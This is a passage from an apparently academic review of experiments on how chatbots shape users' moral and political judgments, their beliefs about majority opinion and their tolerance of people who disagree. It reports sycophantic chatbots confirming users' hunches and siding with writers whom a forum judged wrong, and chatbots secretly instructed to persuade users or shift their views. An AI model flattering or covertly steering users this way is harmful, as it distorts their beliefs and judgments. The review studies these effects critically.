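Krueger and Clement's experiments suggest that people give too little weight to evidence about others. They asked 222 students to imagine the sandwich-board study and estimate how many participants had agreed to wear the board. They then told them that one randomly met participant had agreed, then three, and finally 20 out of 20. By the urn formula, learning that all 20 had agreed should have raised every estimate above 90 percent and reduced the false consensus effect to less than five points. Instead, students who would have worn the board estimated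 67 percent, and those who would have refused estimated 52 percent.

In another of their experiments, students estimated how many people would agree with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Their own answer shifted the estimate by 21 points, and the answer of a randomly chosen student shifted it by less than ten. Under the urn formula, both answers should have the same effect, because one person's answer is as informative as another's. Krueger and Clement also explained the bias to some students and showed some the correct percentage after every estimate. Neither weakened the false consensus effect, though seeing the correct percentages cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19.

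Judging by these results, even an accurate statement from a chatbot about what most people think might change users' estimates much less than it should. But Krueger and Clement's students heard about individuals, and a percentage from a chatbot may sound more authoritative than information about 20 strangers.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user

A chatbot that echoes its users' views does no harm to those who recognise the echo. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) modelled users who don't. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot responds with examples drawn from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one responds with the kind of examples we would expect if the hypothesis were true. The user treats each example as independent evidence and updates their belief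 using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

Batista and Griffiths proved that users' average belief ends up unchanged, even though each user grows increasingly certain of the hypothesis they started with.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that either 70 percent of people condemn estrangement or 30 percent do, and that each of 100 users gives the higher figure a 60 percent chance of being right. Sixty of them mention the higher figure to the chatbot as their hunch, and 40 mention the lower one. The chatbot then describes the views of ten people. The 60 users hear about seven who condemn estrangement and three who accept it, which multiplies the odds of the higher figure by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so they are now 98 percent sure of it. The 40 users hear about three who condemn it and seven who accept it, so they now give the higher figure a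 5 percent chance. The average over all 100 users is still about 60 percent. Nearly all of them now feel certain about public opinion, although they have learned nothing about it.

Researchers who compared only the average estimate before and after such chats would find no effect. To find one, they would have to separate users by initial leaning, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a number game. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers are even. In each round they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were of it, and the chatbot gave them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one told to contradict it might offer 2-8-14.

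With an ordinary chatbot, only 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, yet average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot instructed to confirm guesses had much the same effect (8.4 percent and 9.5 points). When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. In the random group, 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the confirming group, but this could hardly account for such a large difference.

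Flattery does not seem to have been the problem. A chatbot that praised participants' thinking, but had no instructions about which sequences to offer, did somewhat better than the ordinary one, at 11.8 percent. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chat's effect better than flattery did.

The game was about even numbers, which are very different from public opinion, and nobody playing it had strong feelings about the answer. But Batista and Griffiths mention that sycophancy may also deprive users of an independent view when they want to check a social norm. A user might write "surely most people would understand why I stopped speaking to my father" and ask for examples. The chatbot could reply with five sympathetic stories that are all true but are a poor sample of what people think.

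These results seem to conflict with those of Conlon and Schwardmann, whose sycophantic chatbot brought people closer together. Part of the reason is that Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chat with no chat, while Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot's examples with unbiased ones. A chat could easily be better than no chat and still be much worse than unbiased examples. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot also raised a good number of opposing points, whereas in Batista and Griffiths's model every example comes from the user's own hypothesis.

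Users may also allow for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people who expect this agreement discount it and respond mainly when the chatbot is more or less agreeable than usual. In line with this, the ordinary chat narrowed the gap in choices by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by only 0.10 among the rest, though frequent users may differ in other ways. People may also be worse at discounting agreement in a family quarrel than in a decision about savings. Conlon and Schwardmann cite evidence that sycophantic chatbots can make people less willing to repair a conflict.

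### When several AI advisers agree

A user who distrusts one chatbot can ask two more. They will often give the same advice, as Taubenfeld and colleagues found.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how people respond to such agreement. In their main study, 260 people read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They then saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, each with a brief explanation, and could change their answers. Every adviser was right 70 percent of the time.

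People relied on the advisers more when the advisers agreed with each other, but adding advisers did not consistently increase reliance. The table gives the results for panels of three, in percent.

| Prediction | Switched to the panel's answer: all three agreed | Switched: two against one | Kept a correct answer when the panel was wrong: all three agreed | Kept it: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
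| Income | 84 | 44 | 21 | 60 |
| Reoffending | 56 | 28 | 42 | 75 |
| Dating | 63 | 35 | 32 | 65 |

Participants who disagreed with the panel were nearly twice as likely to switch when it was unanimous, and they gave up many correct answers as a result. In panels of five, a single dissenting adviser reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. However, Tsuchiya and Baba didn't randomize when the advisers agreed. Advisers probably agreed more often when a profile pointed clearly one way, so participants may have been responding partly to the profile.

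Participants seem to have treated agreement mostly as information rather than pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AI were between 1.1 and 1.6. Those who felt more pressure switched answers significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. One participant, after repeatedly seeing answers that differed from their own, explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." A few did describe pressure, including one who felt obliged to go along.

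An experiment on moral questions separates information from pressure more clearly, although it used only one AI adviser. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants answered aloud in a video call with six accomplices, who unanimously gave answers that most people would reject. Others heard the same answers, with or without a sentence or two of reasons, from what they thought was an AI but was really a recorded synthetic voice. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's view.

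Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the video calls, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often agreed aloud with a group they privately thought was wrong. With the AI, the figure was 2.6 percent when it gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it didn't. One participant whose AI gave no reasons explained the difference by saying, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

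Venerina and colleagues also report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and that the AI that gave no reasons influenced them less. These comparisons are harder to assess because the paper describes its conformity score inconsistently. The contrast between spoken and written answers doesn't depend on that score, and it supports the idea that a majority claim in a private chat would influence users mainly as information.

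If so, users can easily overvalue agreement among chatbots. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge, which is much less clear for a group of AI agents. If the user who condemns estrangement hears from five chatbots, instead of one, that 70 percent of people agree, and counts each answer as a separate poll of ten people, the result is Beta(38, 17). The estimate rises only from 67 to 69 percent, but its standard deviation falls from 12 points to 6, so the user becomes about twice as certain. If the five chatbots learned from much the same text, that extra certainty has no basis, because their answers amount to one poll reported five times.

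Not everyone makes this mistake. Tsuchiya and Baba describe an earlier study of opinions on social issues in which people regarded AI agents as tools for searching or calculating and did not think the agents were more reliable when they agreed. But an AI agent can influence people by behaving like a peer. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), a chatbot tried to persuade 480 people to eat more regular or balanced meals. In some conversations, a second AI agent raised doubts at first and was then persuaded. Participants changed their attitudes more when this happened, especially if they had chatted with the second agent beforehand. A second agent that was never persuaded had the opposite effect.

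None of these experiments with AI advisers asked participants what other people thought. A user who finds that three chatbots all condemn estrangement might conclude that most people do too, or only that chatbots resemble one another. The user could think the cousin was wrong in either case, but she would seem unusual only if the user concluded that most people condemn estrangement.

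## Chatbot experiments on users' moral and political judgments

A chatbot can change a user's view of estrangement without changing the user's beliefs about what other people think. It may give a reason the user hadn't considered, or the user may trust its verdict. Several experiments show that chatbots and AI writing assistants change people's own moral and political judgments. The researchers don't seem to have asked participants what others think, so we can only infer from the materials whether beliefs about others could explain the results.

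### Five-minute chats about other people's wrongs

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant judged eight cases of moderately bad conduct, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For each case, they rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the conduct was and how much punishment the person deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the case again.

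In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's mind without saying so. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated the conduct above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the cases again.

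The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people who had all three kinds of chat and came back.

| Rating | Type of chat | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality | Strict | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality | Lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Immorality | Neutral | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Punishment | Strict | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment | Lenient | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
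| Punishment | Neutral | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

Teng and colleagues report the changes in immorality ratings as Cohen's *d*, which measures change in standard deviations. For the strict chats, *d* was 1.58 just after the chat and 2.27 two weeks later (2.07 in the paper's abstract). For the lenient chats, it was 0.74 and then 1.04. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the chat.

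The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which makes the results harder to interpret. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time anyway, because any single rating is partly due to chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings in the neutral rounds. Neither changed significantly right after the chat, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell, while those from the lenient rounds stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the neutral and lenient ratings also narrowed, so the lasting effect of the lenient chats may be smaller than the table suggests.

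Five minutes of thinking about a case might also make people's judgments more moderate, whatever the chatbot argues. The neutral chats can't rule this out because they were about other subjects. Testing it would have required a chatbot that discussed the teacher and the ruler without taking a side.

Every participant had both kinds of chat. Comparing people with themselves lets researchers detect changes in a small group, but participants who rate a case, discuss it and immediately rate it again can easily guess what the researchers want to know. Teng and colleagues argue that participants didn't notice the persuasion. Their evidence is indirect: participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. It would have been better to ask participants whether they had noticed.

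Participants could have changed their minds because of what they thought others believed. The researchers instructed the chatbot to raise points such as irreversible harm when arguing for strictness, and pressure on the wrongdoer when arguing for leniency. They didn't ask it to claim majority support, but they did suggest appeals to "common sense", so it may have made some claims about what most people think. The researchers saved the conversations, so somebody could count any such claims.

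Teng and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people's conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than three days. If that holds for moral judgments, an effect that lasts two weeks is probably not conformity. But people in the earlier study may have learned about others' opinions in a very different way.

### Disapproval and punishment

Teng and colleagues report that the effects did not extend to punishment. If so, a chatbot could strengthen a person's objection to some conduct without making them treat anyone more harshly. A user might come to think estrangement is worse than they had supposed, yet see no more reason to penalise the cousin. This user is still tolerant by the academic definition, and now has more to tolerate. A researcher who measured only moral judgment might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had made the user intolerant.

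Punishment ratings probably changed less than immorality ratings, but they may still have changed. When Teng and colleagues combined the strict and lenient chats, they found a small but significant shift in punishment ratings just afterwards, which they could no longer detect two weeks later. After the strict chats alone, the average punishment rating rose by 0.71 points at first and by 1.02 points after two weeks, and the second rise was significant. Both rises were more than half as large as the rise in immorality ratings. With only 26 people, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

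The questions also concerned the wrongdoer, so the study doesn't tell us how participants would have treated someone who merely defended the teacher.

### Advice without reasons

A user who accepts a chatbot's moral advice may find its reasons convincing or may defer to its verdict. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate these possibilities in three studies with British participants. They used everyday dilemmas between a selfish and a generous choice. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants moved a slider on a 100-point scale to show what they thought the person should do.

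In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable, but attributing the advice to him did not significantly change its effect.

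The study found no sign that a chatbot's advice influenced people more than a single philosopher's, though its margin of error allows for a difference of about ten points in either direction. We might expect the chatbot's advice to have more influence if people thought it spoke for the public.

The second study, with 490 people, tested whether a chatbot's track record affects how persuasive its advice is. Participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems they chose themselves. It gave half the participants sensible answers and the other half nonsense. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share. AdviceAI then gave participants advice about one of the dilemmas. This advice was about equally persuasive in both groups, although people who had seen the nonsense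 trusted the chatbot much less.

In the third study, AdviceAI gave all 663 participants sensible answers at first and then recommended the selfish option in the dilemma. What followed the recommendation varied:

- **Good reasons**, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education.
- **No reasons**, only a neutral retelling of the dilemma to keep the length similar.
- **Absurd reasons**, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

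People who got no reasons moved about seven points towards the selfish choice, while those who got absurd reasons moved about seven points away from it. The good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. They mention that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) independently found much the same with a dilemma about sacrificing a life.

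We calculate from the reported averages that people who read good reasons moved by about ten points and those who read none by about seven. Answers varied so much that, with about 220 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. The reasons may therefore have helped somewhat, but most of the shift seems not to have depended on them.

If the verdict alone persuades people, it isn't clear why. They may treat it as evidence because they think the chatbot is good at moral questions, or because they think it repeats what most people would say. But someone who already wants the extra $100 may not treat the verdict as evidence at all, and may just be glad of the approval.

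All three would produce the same seven-point shift. Only the second involves a belief about other people, and Landes and colleagues did not ask participants how many people would keep the promise to the uncle. They did ask whether the recommendation was itself a reason to follow it, and most participants said it was not. People may therefore defer to a verdict without realising it, which would make it hard to learn their reasons by asking them.

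### When a chatbot hides a consensus

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead users about what other people think without mentioning other people. If a user has behaved in a way that most people would condemn and the chatbot replies that the user did nothing wrong, the user may never learn that most people would disagree.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

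In an earlier version of their paper, with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. They also say they used the top comment on each post as the community's verdict, but that forum can be almost evenly split, as Chen and colleagues' dilemmas show. A model that sided with the writer may therefore have agreed with a large minority in some of the 2,000 cases. Still, Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used judgments from paid online participants instead.

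The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a post. In one post, the writer had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas in his brother's home, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended the writer or said the writer was in the wrong, but did not learn what the forum had decided. In the third experiment, 800 people each exchanged eight rounds of messages with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

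Participants whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 2.0 points in the first experiment, 1.5 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Their willingness to make amends, for example by apologising, was lower by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those given the supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those given the critical one.

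These figures compare a supportive chatbot with a critical one, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. The supportive chatbot may have made people more stubborn, or the critical one may have made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, and they note that people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, users may also infer a consensus that the chatbot never mentioned, which is relevant to the cousin's case.

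Participants' beliefs about what other people think could explain part of the result. The critical reply about the pregnancy made a minor claim about majority opinion, that an announcement at six weeks is "generally considered early", while the supportive reply called it natural to share such news. The replies therefore differed in what they implied about other people, as well as in their verdicts. But the questionnaire had no question about how most people would judge the writer.

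Cheng and colleagues suggest a different explanation. In the live chats, the supportive chatbot rarely encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view. A man who doesn't think about how his sister-in-law felt has little reason to apologise to her, whatever he thinks other people believe.

In the second experiment, supportive replies had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants often described even the supportive chatbot as fair or objective. A user who thinks an answer is impartial may assume that impartial people would agree with it, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

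When Chen and colleagues showed people that most of the forum disagreed with them, without giving any arguments, more than a quarter of judgments weakened. A chatbot that told users most people would blame them might therefore lead some to apologise and others to give up a view that was right. The 2,000 writers were in the minority on the forum, but this doesn't prove that each of them had done something wrong.

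Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise, which comes fairly close to how people treat one particular dissenter, because the other person in a quarrel usually disagrees about who was to blame. But willingness to apologise is not the same as tolerance, since someone who sincerely believes they did nothing wrong can refuse to apologise and still be tolerant.

Flattery may also influence political opinions. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* varied both the information and the tone of AI answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. One-sided information strongly affected people's attitudes to this system, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. A flattering tone contains little information about public opinion, so its effect probably doesn't come from beliefs about what others think. However, most people don't have strong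 views about ranked-choice voting.

### Suggestions while people write

Chatbots also help people write, and their suggestions can change what writers think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post for a simulated online discussion about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

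People who wrote with the assistant expressed views closer to its side, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues chose the topic because few people have entrenched views on it.

The researchers also had trouble keeping the assistant on its assigned side. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model began to follow the participant's opinion, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction before the latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions might therefore reinforce what each writer already thinks instead of pushing everyone in one direction.

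Several members of the team later tested more contentious issues in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people and was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). On a five-point scale, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who didn't. Warning people about the bias did not protect them from it. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

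Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, as Scientific American also reports. They weren't a random group, but people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely to disagree with the assistant in the first place, which makes their shift more surprising. Their shift also means that people didn't change their minds only to stay consistent with words they had borrowed.

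Users' beliefs about what other people think could play a part here. Many people know autocomplete from their phones, where it predicts what someone is likely to type next. If a person writes "In my view" and the assistant adds that the death penalty should be illegal, they might assume that people usually finish the sentence this way, and so that the opinion is common.

Two findings suggest that this isn't the main explanation. First, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that similar suggestions had a weaker effect when people saw them as fixed text. The arguments were the same, so something about writing with an assistant must add to the effect, though fixed text may also look less like a prediction of what people usually say. Second, Americans' own opinions hardly moved when the ruling on same-sex marriage changed what they thought others believed, so a vague hint about others' views in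 an autocomplete suggestion probably wouldn't shift people by half a point. But the surveys about the ruling covered weeks of ordinary life, while participants in the writing experiments answered soon after finishing their essays.

According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who write with AI suggestions spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the assistant's ideas. This explanation doesn't involve beliefs about others. Someone who writes about estrangement this way might spend ten minutes on the assistant's point about lonely parents and never think of their own friend with a cruel father.

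Writing assistants could still change perceived norms indirectly, by changing the posts that people read. Suppose 100 people post about estrangement, and 50 of them would have condemned it without an assistant. If an assistant that leans towards condemnation leads ten of the others to condemn it too, readers see a 60 to 40 majority, although no chatbot has made a claim about what most people think. Readers would be right about the group's views if those ten writers had changed their minds, but wrong if they had only accepted convenient wording. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates the related problem of how AI help changes readers' perceptions of a writer and the writer's opinions.

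### How to isolate a majority claim

In these experiments, participants received a verdict, an argument or a suggestion, sometimes with a hint about what other people think. To isolate the effect of claiming that most people hold a view, researchers would have to give all participants the same arguments and make the claim to only some of them.

For example, a chatbot could give every participant the same three reasons for and against cutting off an elderly parent. It would then add one of four endings, chosen at random:

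| Version | What the chatbot adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral sentence |
| 2 | "I think it is wrong." |
| 3 | "Most people think it is wrong." |
| 4 | Both the verdict and the majority claim |

Afterwards, participants would say how wrong they think estrangement is and estimate what percentage of people would agree that it is wrong. Version 1 is needed because just discussing a case may change people's judgments, a possibility Teng and colleagues could not rule out. Landes and colleagues found that a verdict alone can be persuasive, so version 2 is needed too. If researchers compared only versions 1 and 4, they might attribute the verdict's effect to the majority claim.

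Comparing versions 2 and 4 would show what the claim adds once the chatbot has given its own view. If the claim has no further effect on participants' judgments, their estimates would help to explain why. The verdict alone may raise the estimates as much as the claim does, which would mean that users already assume a verdict reflects the common view. Or the claim may raise the estimates further, but participants may not care what most people think.

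If version 3 changes both participants' judgments and their estimates of others' views, even this design would not show whether they changed their judgments because they learned what others think, or changed their judgments first and then assumed that others agreed. Researchers could test this by later telling half of the participants that the claim came from a small, unrepresentative poll. If their estimates and judgments both fell back, the judgments probably depended on the belief about others. If only the estimates fell, the judgments no longer depended on that belief, although people don't always fully discard information they know to be unreliable.

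A chatbot that writes its own answers might say "most people" in any version of the experiment, so researchers should write the replies in advance or check every transcript. To avoid misleading participants, they should also use a true claim about majority opinion, based on a real survey, and leave it out of the other versions.

The experiment would have to be large. A bare verdict moved people by about seven points in the study by Landes and colleagues, and adding a majority claim might move them by only three more. If answers varied as much as they did in that study, researchers would need about 840 people in each version, or nearly 3,400 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference. None of the experiments described here had that many participants, though Williams-Ceci and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each recruited almost as many.

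## Chatbot experiments on attitudes towards people who disagree

No experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot's claim about what most people think affects how users treat those who disagree. Two searches of preprints posted since 2025 found none that varied such a claim and then measured tolerance, although they would have missed work that appeared only in journals.

The closest experiments are about American politics. In most of them, a chatbot plays a member of a political party, and researchers then ask participants how they feel about that party. Participants learn about their opponents or allies rather than what most people think.

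### Ten minutes with the other party

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans. In one study, 500 people rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with six statements, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible". They also estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy. The researchers had told the chatbot, GPT-4o, to answer as a member of the other party. After the conversation, participants made their estimates again.

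| | Democrats judging Republicans | Republicans judging Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Other party's actual average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Chatbot's answers to the same statements | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Average person's error before the chat | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average person's error after the chat | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Rise in warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | 5.1 | 3.5 |

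Democrats thought that the typical Republican would mostly disagree with the statements, but the average Republican mildly agreed. Republicans were much more accurate about Democrats. After the chat, both groups judged the other party's views more accurately and felt warmer towards its members.

The "actual" averages are self-reported. People may describe themselves as greener than they are, and Republicans who take online surveys may differ from other Republicans. Some of the Democrats' apparent error could therefore be a fair judgment of how Republicans behave.

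The study also had no control group, so some people may have become more accurate just by reconsidering a careless first guess. About half of the participants warmed to the other party, and most of the rest didn't change. Democrats whose estimates improved more tended to warm more (a correlation of 0.22). Republicans showed no such relationship, so corrected beliefs can't be the only reason people warmed.

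### How a biased chatbot can make people more accurate

Both chatbots gave more extreme answers than the people they represented. The Republican chatbot scored 0.65 points below the average Republican, and the Democratic chatbot scored 0.43 points above the average Democrat. Lira Luttges and colleagues explain that an imperfect guide can still help if it is less wrong than the person it guides.

This explanation fits the average Democrat, whose estimate of Republicans (2.16) was further from the true average (3.73) than the chatbot's (3.08). But whether a chatbot helps also depends on whether the user's estimate starts above or below the true average, and how far it moves towards the chatbot's. The table shows what would happen to three Democrats who each moved halfway from their own estimate to the chatbot's.

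| Estimate before | Error before | Estimate after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.16 | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.11 |
| 3.50 | 0.23 | 3.29 | 0.44 |
| 4.20 | 0.47 | 3.64 | 0.09 |

The Democrat who starts at 3.50 becomes less accurate, as would anyone whose estimate lay between the chatbot's answer and the truth, however little they moved towards that answer. The Democrat who starts at 4.20 becomes more accurate, even though the chatbot's error was larger than theirs, because the two errors were in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

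A chatbot like this would therefore mislead many users who were already well informed. It would also mislead the average Democrat if its answers were more exaggerated. If they had averaged 1.5, for example, a Democrat who started at 2.16 would have moved further from the truth.

Republicans became more accurate after the chat, even though their average estimate of Democrats had been off by only 0.19, compared with 0.43 for the chatbot's estimate. The group average was deceptive because individual Republicans had missed by 0.70 on average, some guessing too high and others too low, and their errors had largely cancelled out. The chat seems to have helped people who were far off more than it hurt those who were nearly right.

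These calculations use the chatbots' answers to the questionnaire, but the Republican chatbot may have sounded more moderate in conversation. In another of the studies, when a Democrat asked the Republican chatbot about environmental policy, it replied that protecting the environment was important but had to be balanced against growth and jobs.

The same reasoning applies to majority claims. Suppose 55 percent of people condemn cutting off an elderly parent, but a chatbot says 70 percent do. A user who guessed 95 percent and moves halfway to the chatbot's figure will be off by 27.5 points instead of 40. A user who guessed 60 percent and does the same will be off by 10 points instead of 5. The same false claim would make the cousin seem less unusual to the first user and more unusual to the second.

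### Cats, dogs and Space Invaders

To find out whether the conversation itself made people warmer towards Republicans, Lira Luttges and colleagues randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a Republican chatbot about environmental policy, debate with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, or play Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100 on average, which is still quite cold, compared with 17.0 in the second group and 17.1 in the third. Ten minutes of debating cats and dogs with a chatbot was evidently not enough to make people warmer.

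The researchers asked people in the Republican-chatbot group, but not the other groups, to play a non-partisan policy researcher who wanted to learn how Republicans think. Playing this role may have made people more open-minded, whatever the chatbot said.

Lira Luttges and colleagues think that people warmed mainly because the chatbots contradicted their stereotypes, not because the chatbots were friendly. A language model rated the conversations in three of the studies from 1 to 5 for how much the chatbot contradicted stereotypes. The average was 2.83 for chatbots that represented a party and 1.33 for the one that debated cats and dogs. The differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller. But the scoring rules gave a 1 to any chatbot that didn't represent a social group, so the cats-and-dogs chatbot was bound to score low. To separate the effect of information from that of friendliness,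 researchers would need to compare a Republican chatbot that contradicted people's stereotypes with an equally friendly one that confirmed them.

### Choosing to talk to a real opponent

In another experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues measured behaviour as well as feelings. They had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talk for five minutes, either about immigration with a chatbot from the other party or about cats and dogs. Participants then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflecting on their own death, and had to do whichever they chose.

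Sixty-one percent of those who had talked about cats and dogs chose the conversation, compared with 67 percent of those who had talked to the other party's chatbot. The difference was statistically significant but small. A study would need about 1,000 people in each group, roughly twice as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The researchers had also rewritten the chatbot's instructions for this experiment, telling it to admit where its own side was wrong, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view and mention shared values when they came up. Participants may therefore have expected a real opponent to be just as gracious. If so, some may have been disappointed, which could make them less willing to have a second conversation.

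A separate study asked 608 people how long they would reflect on death to avoid talking about immigration for three minutes with a partner who disagreed with them. The average was 9.65 minutes if the partner was human and 5.06 if it was a chatbot, but the medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. Most people had little preference between the two, while a minority would reflect on death for much longer to avoid a human. Chatbots might be most useful for this minority, who are unlikely to sign up for a face-to-face discussion.

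### Most of the warmth fades

In the last study, 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute conversation, either about environmental policy with a Republican chatbot or about cats and dogs. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans 9.75 points higher than the others did. A week later, 924 of the participants returned, and the difference had shrunk to 1.03 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

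Lira Luttges and colleagues did find a small lasting effect when they analysed people's ranks instead of their scores, and again when they combined this study with a follow-up to the Space Invaders experiment. The effect was mostly among the more extreme partisans, and neither was the main planned analysis. The researchers suggest that repeated conversations, which nobody in these studies had, might build lasting warmth.

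The estimate of the immediate effect could also be slightly too large. In both experiments that included only Democrats, fewer people remained in the Republican-chatbot group than in the cats-and-dogs group (198 compared with 244, and 524 compared with 580). This may be chance, but some people who disliked the Republican chatbot may have dropped out or stopped paying attention, and the researchers excluded anyone who did either.

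### When an opponent agrees and an ally doesn't

People usually expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Americans to each choose a political issue, write down their view of it, and exchange up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party or the other one and, whichever party it claimed, either agreed or disagreed with the participant's view.

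Participants rated both parties from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. They also estimated how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with what they had written, a second-order belief. The table compares three groups with participants whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| | Own party, disagreed | Other party, agreed | Other party, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in warmth between the two parties (points out of 100) | −3.1 | −5.3 | −3.0 |
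| Satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5) | −0.80 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to discuss politics with the chatbot's party (1 to 5) | −0.23 | −0.63 | −0.82 |

The gap in warmth narrowed in all three groups, but for different reasons. People whose opponent agreed with them felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. People whose ally disagreed with them mostly felt colder towards their own party, by 2.3 points. Researchers would call both changes a reduction in polarization, though only the first involves liking opponents more. The second is a little worrying for someone like the cousin, who belongs to the family that disapproves of her, although Kim and colleagues didn't ask what people thought of the ally who disagreed with them.

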